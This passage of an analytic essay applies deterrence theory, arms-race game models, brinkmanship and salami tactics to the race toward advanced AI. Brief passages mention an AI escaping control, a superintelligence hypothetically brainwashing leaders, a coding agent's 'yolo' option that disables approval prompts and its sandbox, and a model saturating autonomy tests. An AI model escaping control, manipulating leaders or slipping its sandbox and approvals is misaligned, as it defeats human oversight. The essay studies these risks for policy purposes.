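In 2026, AI systems do much of the programming at frontier companies, but the developers' own assessments found no sustained doubling of progress that they could attribute to AI. Faster coding may not speed up research equally if experiments still wait for computing power or for people to judge the results. Even with a sustained doubling, the leader in the example would do only 12 months' worth of work by the time its rival reached the leader's starting point. These findings count against the claim that a runaway lead has already begun, but they don't rule one out later, because the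 argument is about what happens once people are no longer needed for most of the work.

The other part of the case concerns weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out the main obstacle, nuclear retaliation. Pimpale addresses this obstacle in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* AI-assisted research might produce sensors that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and missiles accurate enough to destroy them. A state that could find and destroy all its rivals' submarines and launchers at once would escape nuclear retaliation.

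### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

James Fearon, whose model of war Goldstein applies to people and AI systems, thinks such an escape is very unlikely. He explained why in September 2025 in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and he uses "AGI" to include superintelligence.

Fearon begins with Schelling's observation that a nuclear power can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now even the United States cannot safely invade it. A state that grew vastly richer through AI would face the same difficulty with any nuclear-armed rival.

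Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. To change this, AI would have to let a state destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before they were fired or stop nearly all of them after launch.

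A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Suppose the enemy has 300 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is about 5%, and on average three survive. Even at 99.9%, the chance that at least one survives is about 26%.

The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation against its real target, so thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together for the first time during the attack. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success, and a leader would have to risk losing several cities based on an estimate that nobody could check.

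Greater intelligence cannot supply missing information. If a general chooses a direction of attack by tossing a coin in private, no computer can work out the choice beforehand. A defender can likewise move its weapons at random and surround them with decoys to hide them from an attacker. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be impossible for any computer.

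The defender could also change where it keeps its weapons. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

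Fearon expects the damage from hacking command systems to be temporary, so an attacker who hacked them instead of finding each weapon would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. The defender could disconnect critical systems from outside networks more thoroughly and protect its radio messages with printed tables of random codes.

Fearon considers a perfect defence even harder to build than a perfect first strike. Missiles can change course at random in flight, and cheap decoys make the defender's task much harder. An attacker that feared AI might take over its missiles after launch could program them beforehand and send no further instructions, although this would be dangerous. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop underwater drones or a bomb smuggled in along drug-trafficking routes.

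Finally, after a weapon is invented, somebody still has to build factories, settle disputes between organisations and train people or robots before an army can use it. This gives rivals time to respond. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a related point about conventional war. An AI might find the way through well-prepared defences that minimises losses, but the attacker's losses would still be heavy.

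### What Fearon's argument leaves open

Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI could brainwash generals or political leaders, though he regards such powers as fanciful. He argues that no useful discussion of policy is possible if one can imagine any ability that physics allows. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger that is hard to imagine may not be improbable. People speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm them could resemble gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

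This reply shows that nobody can be certain Fearon is right, but it doesn't make any particular attack more likely. A more practical weakness in Fearon's argument is that many of his countermeasures take time. A state could not redesign its submarines or reorganise its command system in six months. But the leader would also need time to build its new weapons, so a short lead would be decisive only if the leader could attack mostly with software or turn its ideas into weapons much faster than its rival could prepare.

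Fearon accepts that AI could weaken today's nuclear forces and set off a dangerous arms race to restore them. He also thinks a state with better AI might seize territory its rival would not risk nuclear war to keep. A state that came second could therefore suffer serious losses but still survive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state that had learned to control its AI would still face other catastrophic risks, such as misuse, so it might be unable to use its lead safely.

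### The risk of preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines when that race might lead a state to attack. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises a later version in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), and lists its four main variables. The last column of the table applies them to AGI, using Clark's summary and the research on sabotage.

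| Variable | What makes an attack more likely | How AGI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Leaders expect it to be large, fast and lasting | High if automated research gives the first country a durable lead, and lower if AI spreads slowly |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Force would stop the rival or delay it for long | Higher if progress depends on a few data centres, and lower if there are many with backups |
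| Cost of an attack | The attacker expects to avoid a wider war | Very high for open attacks on a nuclear power, lower for covert sabotage |
| Perceived inevitability of conflict | Leaders expect the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | Depends mostly on relations between the two governments |

An attack becomes attractive when several of these conditions hold at once. A leader who expects a huge shift in power still has little reason to attack if force would delay the rival by only a month. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 showed that data centres are vulnerable, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

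Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war low. They found preventive war more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

This matters for MAIM, which relies on the state behind to threaten the leader. A state that already has AGI may have better weapons and intelligence, so it could expect to lose less by attacking than its rival would. If the leader is the more likely attacker, the state behind may be too weak to restrain it and may also have to fear being attacked first. The low probability of such an attack is somewhat reassuring, but that estimate depends on a political judgement about leaders nobody has yet seen in this position.

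### What past preemptive wars can show

Few wars have begun because of the fear that Schelling described. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states since 1816 and found only three that were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel began. Reiter thought the political consequences of attacking first often deterred leaders.

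Three cases out of 67 is about 4%. Even if one treats these wars as a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Estimating how often fear leads to war would also require knowing how many times leaders were afraid but held back, and the count leaves those crises out. Rare events can still matter greatly, as the First World War did.

None of the three wars was between two nuclear powers, and none concerned a technology that might give one side a lasting advantage. Reiter's count also leaves out preventive attacks, the kind AI is more likely to provoke. Covert sabotage might also avoid the political backlash that restrained leaders in the past. The count gives good reason to doubt that frightened states usually strike first, but it is a poor basis for estimating the risk in an AI race.

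### When leaders believe in an advantage that doesn't exist

Even if Fearon is right about weapons, leaders might still attack out of a mistaken fear, as Karl Mueller warns. But Mueller adds, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that they would also have to decide that attacking was worth the risk. China's leaders might instead let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the research and try to put it to better use, in which case destroying American laboratories would work against them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

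Fearon's argument is compatible with Mueller's. Fearon gives leaders a reason not to panic, and Mueller explains why that reason has to persuade them. In a RAND model of the race, the decision to accelerate likewise depends on the perceived benefits of going first and the perceived risks.

Clark argues that advisers who tell government leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful may help them prepare, but may also make a preventive attack more likely. Advisers can reduce this danger by also explaining how doubtful a lasting military advantage is.

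### Whether speed makes the race safer

Sarah Kreps's case for a faster, more open race, which Miles Brundage opposes, is also based on the danger of mistaken beliefs. In the same collection, Kreps compares the 15 to 30 years she expects before full AGI with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI might itself help to prevent such crises by simulating, for example, how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics or how the rival might interpret a military move.

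Kreps assumes that governments could follow one another's progress through published tests, the scale of training and similar signs, and she doesn't ask them to publish everything. But she concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it is open while its rival is secretive.

Brundage thinks this pressure is already causing harm. Two years before he wrote, companies sometimes held models back for many months before release, whereas their reports now typically describe external testing that lasts days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to one another so quickly that a conflict escalates before people understand it. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas and agreements for avoiding war, but AI might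 change the military situation within weeks.

Their disagreement depends on how much haste raises the yearly risk of a disastrous crisis. If that risk is 2% a year, the total risk over 20 years is about 33%, and shortening the period to five years reduces it to about 10%. But if haste raises the yearly risk to 8%, the total over five years is about 34%, so the shorter period doesn't reduce the risk. Kreps's argument requires the yearly risk to rise proportionally less than the period shrinks. Brundage's evidence of shorter testing suggests that the yearly risk does rise, but not by how much. Her proposal also depends on openness, which becomes harder to obtain as states race faster.

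### What would settle the question

RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on a policy exercise, found that participants wanted the American government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave its first owner a durable advantage. Some of the evidence needed can be measured. The case for a runaway lead would be stronger if AI doubled or tripled the pace of research and kept it there, and stronger still if the second-placed developer started taking longer to match each of the leader's advances. The case would be weaker if rivals kept catching up within months, even if research had become much faster.

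The time between a new design and a working weapon matters just as much. If a country used AI to cut this time from ten years to one, that would cast doubt on Fearon's expectation that rivals will have time to respond. Nuclear powers could also test part of his argument by using AI to hunt for their own submarines in exercises. It would be alarming if they repeatedly found the submarines, but repeated failure, especially against new decoys, would support that part of his argument.

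However, no government could test a complete disarming strike, and a government that learned to find submarines would want to keep this secret. Its rivals might then have to judge the danger from indirect signs, such as where it sends its ships and what it spends on missile defence, and they could overestimate or underestimate it. The experts could therefore agree about the technology while rival governments still disagreed.

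## Whether a shared risk of disaster restrains rivals

If a developer lost control of a superintelligence, its own country and a rival country could both suffer. This shared danger might persuade both countries to slow down. One of them might also use the danger to pressure the other, as nuclear powers have done with the danger of war.

### Threats to raise a risk

Schelling imagined two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, the threat becomes believable, because he only has to accept some risk of drowning until the other rows, rather than choose to drown.

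An ideal device for coercing an enemy through shared risk would be a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, at odds both sides know, and an unlucky number sets off a total war. The owner shows the enemy that nobody can stop the box until the enemy meets the owner's demands. The enemy then gains nothing by doubting the owner's nerve, since the owner has no decision left to make. But the odds have to be low enough to give the enemy time to comply. At a risk of 1% a week, the chance of war is about 10% within ten weeks and 41% within a year.

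In *Randomization of Promises and Threats*, another chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling worked out how large such a risk should be. Suppose the target of a threat gains 10 if it defies the threat and avoids disaster, but loses 90 if defiance leads to disaster, which happens with probability q. Defying is worth 10(1 − q) − 90q, or 10 − 100q, on average. Complying is worth 0, so the target complies once q exceeds 10%.

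Now suppose the threatener loses 20 if the target defies it and no disaster follows, and 1,000 if a disaster occurs. Suppose 10% of targets will defy any threat, perhaps because they misunderstand it or cannot control their own forces.

| Threat | Calculation | Average cost to the threatener |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every target defies, at a cost of 20 | 20 |
| Certain disaster | 10% × 1,000 | 100 |
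| 15% risk of disaster | 10% × (15% × 1,000 + 85% × 20) | 16.7 |
| Just over 10% risk | 10% × (10% × 1,000 + 90% × 20) | 11.8 |

The best threat is the smallest one that still works. If the risk is above about 18%, the threatener is better off making no threat. If more than about 17% of targets are impossible to deter, no threat is worth making.

A threat can also cause a disaster before a willing target has time to comply. In Schelling's example, a driver threatens an armed hitchhiker by pressing the accelerator to the floor, and may crash before the man can throw his gun out of the window. Suppose the smallest effective threat in the table also carries a 1% risk of this kind. This adds 90% × 1% × 1,000, or 9, to the average loss, bringing it to 20.8, which is slightly worse than making no threat.

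### The brink in Cuba

Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, rather than the cliff edge people often imagine, where a leader can look down and decide whether to jump. A leader who steps onto the slope may slip despite his best efforts and drag his adversary down with him. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. A crisis becomes a competition in taking risks, in which each side hopes the other will find the danger intolerable first.

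The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis. Neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted a nuclear war, but neither fully controlled his own forces. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles.

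In return for the withdrawal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade the island and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. In *The Cuban missile crisis as a dynamic chicken game*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath find the usual story of a one-sided American threat inadequate and instead model the crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time. Zagare (2014) surveyed game theorists' explanations of the crisis and judged Schelling's inconsistent with the consensus interpretation of events. The crisis is better evidence that a shared risk can push both sides into a bargain than that the bolder side wins.

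### Three forms of the AI race

Whether a shared risk could restrain rivals in AI depends on what each would gain by racing. The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) considers two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. One will reach AGI first and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of being first, x, is below 50%. If either accelerates, both face an expected loss, c, from the risk of catastrophe.

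Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this increase is more than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is less than c, each prefers to be careful if the other is careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

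Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, so accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by 20. Suppose also that losing control of AI would cost each country 200. If accelerating creates a 5% risk of this, c is 10, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Country 1 races** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

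If the risk is 20%, c rises to 40, and the race becomes a stag hunt:

| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 60, 60 | 0, 40 |
| **Country 1 races** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Abraham and colleagues find that their model produces a game of chicken only under conditions they consider generally unrealistic, such as careful development making a country more likely to come first. But they assume that one racing country is enough to create the whole risk, and they acknowledge that dropping this assumption would change the game. If the risk is 5% when one country races and 20% when both do, the result is chicken:

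| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Country 1 races** | 70, 30 | 20, 20 |

These differences matter to a government considering a threat to race. In chicken, a country that visibly commits to racing can make its rival hold back, because the rival prefers 30 to 20. In the stag hunt, the same commitment makes the rival race too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the commitment changes nothing, since the rival will race anyway. Such a commitment therefore helps only if a second racer would make the race much more dangerous.

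In the stag hunt, racing is the better choice once the chance that the rival will race exceeds 1 − 20/c. This threshold is 50% when c is 40 and 90% when c is 200. The greater the shared danger, the surer a country must be that its rival will race before racing is the better choice. But as in Tan's model of AGI deployment, no shared danger is large enough to restrain a country whose rival is certain to race.

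Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries agree about the size of the risk. If the countries disagree, one government that doubts the danger can keep both racing. Suppose the United States puts the risk at 20% and China at 5%. China will then race whatever the United States does. If the United States knows this, it will race too, because by its own estimate its payoff is 20 if it races and 0 if it holds back.

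Restraint is easier if the countries can respond to each other before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues describe a version with repeated rounds, in which each country stays careful until the other accelerates and then races for good. If we ignore any benefits before AGI, a country that cheats in the prisoner's dilemma above brings on the expected loss of 10, but gains its advantage of 20 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of this is above 50%. The threat to resume racing can deter cheating while AGI is distant and cheating is easy to see, but it weakens as AGI gets closer.

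### How rivals trade safety for speed

In other models, rivals choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an influential early model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined teams that could gain speed by giving up safety. The best-performing team always won, and only its own precautions determined whether disaster followed. Teams that were hostile enough could become more reckless when they knew more about one another's abilities.

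*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models the outcome as less certain, because luck also matters in research. A state with a performance lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is very large, even a tiny lead almost guarantees a win.

Suppose two equally capable states each have a 90% chance of using the technology safely if they win, and one can gain a lead of 0.1 by reducing its own chance to 80%. If that state values its own safe victory at 1, and both a disaster and a rival victory at 0, staying careful gives it an expected payoff of 90% × 50%, or 0.45. When m is 1, cutting safety raises its chance of winning only to 52.5% and lowers its payoff to 0.42. When m is 10, cutting safety raises its chance of winning to 73% and its payoff to about 0.58. If the state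 instead valued a safe victory by its rival at 0.9, it would stay careful even when m is 10, because its payoff would be 0.86 from staying careful and only 0.80 from cutting safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness about capabilities can help or harm. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may drastically cut safety to win when they learn they are close. On balance, openness reduced the risk unless the race was highly decisive, meaning that a slight lead almost guaranteed victory. This supports Sarah Kreps's argument for openness in many races, but not in highly decisive ones like the race in the experiment with visible rockets.

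Their result concerns how reliably a lead wins the race, not how much the winner gains. They also found that the danger was greater when the eventual loser's carelessness could cause a disaster, because each state then relied partly on the other's precautions.

A state that is slightly behind may be especially dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a capable and very hostile laggard will gamble on risky technology, and that the shared risk falls if it catches up. A laggard that is less hostile or much weaker waits. The paper also found that safety research can be partly or wholly self-defeating. Suppose a powerful system has a 20% risk of disaster and a weaker one has 5%. A state would lose 100 in a disaster, and it values the powerful system at 10 more than the weaker one. The powerful system's extra risk means an average loss of 15, so the state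 chooses the weaker system. If research cuts the powerful system's risk to 12%, the average loss from the extra risk is only 7, and the state switches. The research has raised the actual risk from 5% to 12%. It would make everyone safer only if it brought the powerful system's risk below 5%.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, considers rivals who each develop a version of a technology, choose how tightly to restrict it, and then compete with it. Looser restrictions make a version stronger, but the risk of a catastrophe for everyone depends on the loosest version. A player who is more careful than the most reckless one loses strength without making anyone safer. The others therefore match the most reckless player, even if they value winning much less.

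In Polborn's numerical example, the lowest probability of catastrophe that rivals can sustain is

1 / (1 + [N²/(N − 1)] × [(1 + π/N)/(απ)])

N is the number of rivals, π is the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how much the strength of a rival's technology affects its odds of winning. If one of two rivals makes its technology 10% stronger, its odds of winning rise from even to about 1.3 to 1 when α is 3, and to about 17 to 1 when α is 30. The table shows the probability of catastrophe when π is 0.1, meaning each rival would lose ten times as much in a catastrophe as it would gain by winning.

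| Number of rivals | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

Two rivals are the worst case because a small increase in strength is less likely to beat many competitors than one. However, a new competitor may be more reckless than the others. If α is 3 and a third rival with a π of 0.3 joins two with a π of 0.1, the probability rises from 6.7% to 15.4%. Polborn's result therefore only weakly supports spreading AI development more widely.

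His model also has an equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because one player's caution is useless when the others have none. As in the stag hunt, each player has to expect the others to choose the safer outcome, not just know that it exists.

### Whether racing is brinkmanship

Brinkmanship in Schelling's sense works only if both sides share the risk, the target can see it, the threatener raises it on purpose, and it falls when the target complies.

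Rivals in an AI race may share the risk of disaster, though an accident with a weaker system might hurt mainly the country that caused it.

Rivals developing AI cannot judge the risk nearly as well as they could judge the known odds of the roulette wheel, because nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of an AI that does not yet exist. A period without disaster is only weak evidence that the risk is low, and Schelling compared it to surviving one round of Russian roulette. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10% should still give the higher figure a 38% chance after five safe years. Companies also make many safety decisions in private, which makes the risk harder for their rivals to judge.

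Early work on the atomic bomb shows how people can race under a shared risk without using it as a threat. American physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Compton later said he would stop if the chance of ignition was above about three in a million, and the work continued when calculations put the chance slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy". He also cites Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who wrote in his memoir that a similar fear contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. The danger may have helped to restrain Germany, but the Americans did not know this and kept racing.

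AI companies take risks to get ahead, and most would prefer to get ahead without them, whereas someone practising brinkmanship wants the adversary to feel the danger. Schelling himself raised the strongest objection to this distinction when he noted that a threat that leaves something to chance can exist without anyone intending it. For example, when governments put their forces on alert in a crisis, they may make an accidental war more likely, and this risk may deter an aggressor. Frontier companies' statements that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do could have a similar effect, because each company would know that its own recklessness might make the others more reckless. But Schelling reserved the word "brinkmanship" for deliberately creating a risk.

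With AI, the risk also might not fall if the target complied. Khrushchev could remove most of the danger over Cuba by withdrawing the missiles, but if China stopped developing AI, American companies would still have each other to race against. The United States might become more careful if it had a safe lead, as Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, but China would have no guarantee of this. And if an AI had already escaped control, no concession could restore that control.

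AI racing resembles brinkmanship in that rivals run a shared risk they do not fully control, but they usually run it to win a prize rather than to force a concession. It would become brinkmanship if, for example, a government announced that it would keep loosening its safety rules until its rival accepted inspections. That government would be like the driver with the hitchhiker, except that it would not know how far it could loosen the rules before causing a disaster. The sabotage envisaged in MAIM is closer to Schelling's idea, because each attack would raise the risk of war and the target could reduce that risk by stopping its project.

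## Whether a limit can hold when capabilities grow in small steps

A limit can fail without anyone openly defying it. AI systems usually improve a little at a time, and each new model may seem too close to the last to justify a drastic response. Schelling described how a patient rival can exploit small steps. Some writers on AI think small steps can also undermine limits even when nobody plans it.

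### The child at the edge of the water

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling joked that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child who has been told not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in, reasoning that he is not yet "in". If nobody objects, he stands up, because no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades, going a little deeper each time, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

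Suppose a defender loses 10 by responding to an intrusion and 2 from each step of it that he lets pass. No single step is worth resisting, but after ten steps he has lost 20, twice what he would have lost by responding at the start.

A defender who knew that all ten steps were coming would resist the first, but usually he can't know this. The political scientist Richard Maass models the problem in *Salami Tactics* (2021), where the defender weighs what he would lose by retaliating against what he expects to lose now and later if he doesn't. In the table, a defender who resists loses 10 but stops the current step and all later ones. If he accepts a step, the intruder either stops there or goes on to take everything that remains.

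| Step under way | Loss if the intruder takes this step and all later ones | Resisting is worthwhile if the chance of a further advance is above |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 44% |
| Third | 16 | 57% |
| Fifth | 12 | 80% |
| Sixth | 10 | Never worthwhile |

Each step gives the defender more evidence that the intruder means to continue but also leaves less to save, so by the time the defender is sure, he may have no reason to fight.

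Small steps can erode a commitment because nobody enforces one against every minor violation. As Schelling observed, a country is unlikely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. An intruder can therefore test a commitment with a small trespass. If he meets resistance, he can call it an accident. Otherwise, he has set a precedent and can go further next time.

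Pushing past a limit in small steps can also fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used this tactic in Cuba for a long time without realising that the United States would tolerate only so much. He suspected that the Korean War, too, began as an attack that its planners hoped was small enough for the United States to ignore.

### Ways to stop a gradual advance

The obvious way to limit capabilities that grow in small steps is to draw a discrete line, like the ones that limited past wars. Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* that a rule allowing ten nuclear weapons would lead people to ask why eleven weren't allowed (the passage is reproduced online as *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*).

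A defender can also make his response automatic, as the Western powers did with the garrison in Berlin. If the intruder would lose 15 from the response to his first step, he will not take that step to gain 2, and the defender never has to decide whether a loss of 2 is worth a fight. But an automatic response would also punish the drunken soldiers.

Small penalties avoid this problem. Suppose the defender can answer each step with a penalty that reduces the intruder's payoff by 3 and his own by 1. If the intruder gains 2 from a step, taking it now leaves him 1 worse off, and the defender risks little by showing that he will respond. Schelling's example of a donor who cuts aid slightly for each small misuse works the same way.

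Schelling also suggested that defenders who can't build a reliable tripwire could use "an occasional booby trap placed at random". If the defender punishes only one step in five, but with a penalty of 15, the intruder still faces an average penalty of 3 per step. This doesn't require an exact line, but the defender must be willing to be unreasonable now and then, and others must know this.

### How states take territory

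In salami tactics, each step is a fait accompli, meaning that the intruder changes the situation first and leaves the defender to decide whether to fight to reverse it. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), the political scientist Dan Altman found that states gain territory this way far more often than by threat. He later counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, as reported in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). Maass cites Altman's ratio as roughly nine to one, which would imply about a dozen gains by threat.

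Two-thirds of the land grabs in Altman's thesis targeted a grey area, either an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. In his account of crises, the challenger looks for a gap in the other side's red line and takes as much as it can without firing first. In the usual account, each side tries to prove that it is willing to fight.

Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), he finds that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have persisted. Miscalculated seizures also started many of the wars of that period, so taking territory in small pieces is risky for the state that does it.

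Counts of attempts to challenge red lines leave out the governments that saw a clear line and never tried, so we can't use them to measure how often red lines work. They do show that challengers probe the grey areas, which is discouraging for AI because most of the proposed lines consist largely of grey area.

### Fences on a slope

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how a person can abandon a principle in small steps when there is no natural stopping place, even if no opponent is pushing him. Alexander imagines offering the pacifist Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might sensibly take five and give the money to charity. But by the sixth pill he is only 95% as pacifist as he was at first, and he doesn't mind dropping to 90%. If he keeps accepting slightly worse versions of himself,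 he eventually becomes a killer.

Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary point on the slope that someone commits in advance to defend. For example, Gandhi could set his limit at five pills, though nothing about that number is special, and give a friend his most valued possessions to destroy if he takes a sixth.

Small concessions can also weaken a coalition until it can no longer protect its members. In another of Alexander's examples, 49% of a country's people are atheists who hate religion, and 51 small faiths have 1% each. If the Zoroastrians let the government ban the Taoists, Sikhs and Jains, the remaining believers are down to 48%, and the atheists can outvote them and ban the rest.

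Alexander doesn't think every slope is slippery. Several European countries have banned Holocaust denial for years without sliding into general censorship. A step is dangerous when it changes people's willingness or ability to oppose the next one.

AI may meet that condition. David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, argues in *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* (2026) that early proposals for red lines treated AI acting independently online as plainly unacceptable, but companies now sell AI that does this. The debate is now about permissions and monitoring. One programming agent has an option, nicknamed "yolo", that turns off its approval prompts and the sandbox that isolates it from other systems. Every business that comes to rely on such agents also has a reason to oppose limits on them. But people sometimes relax a rule because experience has shown it to be too strict, so a change of mind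 is not in itself evidence of erosion.

### Slicing, drift and the missing defender

Maass reserves the term "salami tactics" for deliberate steps by one rival against another. He doesn't require the steps to follow a master plan, since a leader may take opportunities as they arise. The table applies this definition to AI.

| Situation | Who advances | Who could resist | Salami tactics? |
|---|---|---|---|
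| A state automates AI research in steps too small to provoke sabotage | The state | Its rivals | Yes |
| A developer splits up a training run to stay below a legal limit | The developer | Regulators or inspectors | Yes |
| A company reads its own safety threshold more loosely as its models approach it | The company's managers | Its safety staff, and outsiders who relied on the threshold | Only if the managers mean to avoid a response |
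| Competing companies each release a slightly more capable model | No single party | Nobody with authority over them all | No, this is drift |

People apply the term "salami tactics" to gradual growth in AI capabilities because in both cases each step seems too small to be worth resisting. But a strategist takes small steps because a large one would meet resistance, and he may give up if the small ones start to do him more harm than good. AI companies take small steps mostly because the technology improves that way. Punishing one company leaves the others with as much reason to continue as before, and perhaps with a chance to get ahead, so a penalty would have to apply to all of them.

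Drift may also have no defender in Schelling's sense. Suppose ten governments would share the loss of 20 equally. Each would lose 2 from the whole advance, so none would give up 10 to stop it alone, even if it were certain that every step was coming. They would do much better to contribute 1 each, but that requires an agreement. The public is an even less likely defender because it benefits from new models, whereas a child's parents gain nothing when he wades deeper.

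The word "slicing" is therefore accurate for a state hiding its progress from a rival. Using it for the whole industry implies that someone is responsible and could be deterred, which may not be true.

### Tripwire capabilities

Holden Karnofsky has proposed fixing the stopping places in advance. His *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) starts from if-then commitments, under which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability must either have certain safeguards in place or delay. He calls the capability that triggers this duty a tripwire.

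A tripwire should correspond to a plausible way of doing very large harm. Karnofsky looked for at least a substantial chance of $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of $100 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to build, since companies can adopt easy ones straight away. He left out some threats that society could adapt to, such as fraud, because banks would improve their detection before the losses grew too large.

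His six candidates include the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, to find or exploit valuable software flaws much faster, and to automate AI research. The other three concern state weapons programmes, state hacking and cheap mass persuasion.

Karnofsky's most useful idea for capabilities that grow in small steps is the "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that anyone could feasibly run. Most tests are much easier than the thing people fear. If a model can't answer questions about biological weapons, it surely can't guide an amateur through building one, but once it can answer them, the test is no longer informative. A limit eval might have the model coach an amateur through a harmless task that is just as difficult. A model that succeeded might still not be dangerous, but no practical test would be left to show this, and Karnofsky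 argues that the developer should then treat it as dangerous.

Anthropic met this problem in early 2026, when it reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of the automated tests it used to rule out the next level of autonomy. According to a comment on Manheim's essay, the company instead asked 16 of its staff whether the model could probably replace an entry-level employee within three months. Eleven said no and five said yes or probably. The company then interviewed only those five again and concluded that the model was below the threshold. The commenter objected that the company had scrutinised only the answers that were inconvenient for it. A limit eval would have been slower and more expensive, because the model would have had to do the job, but its result would have been much harder to dispute.

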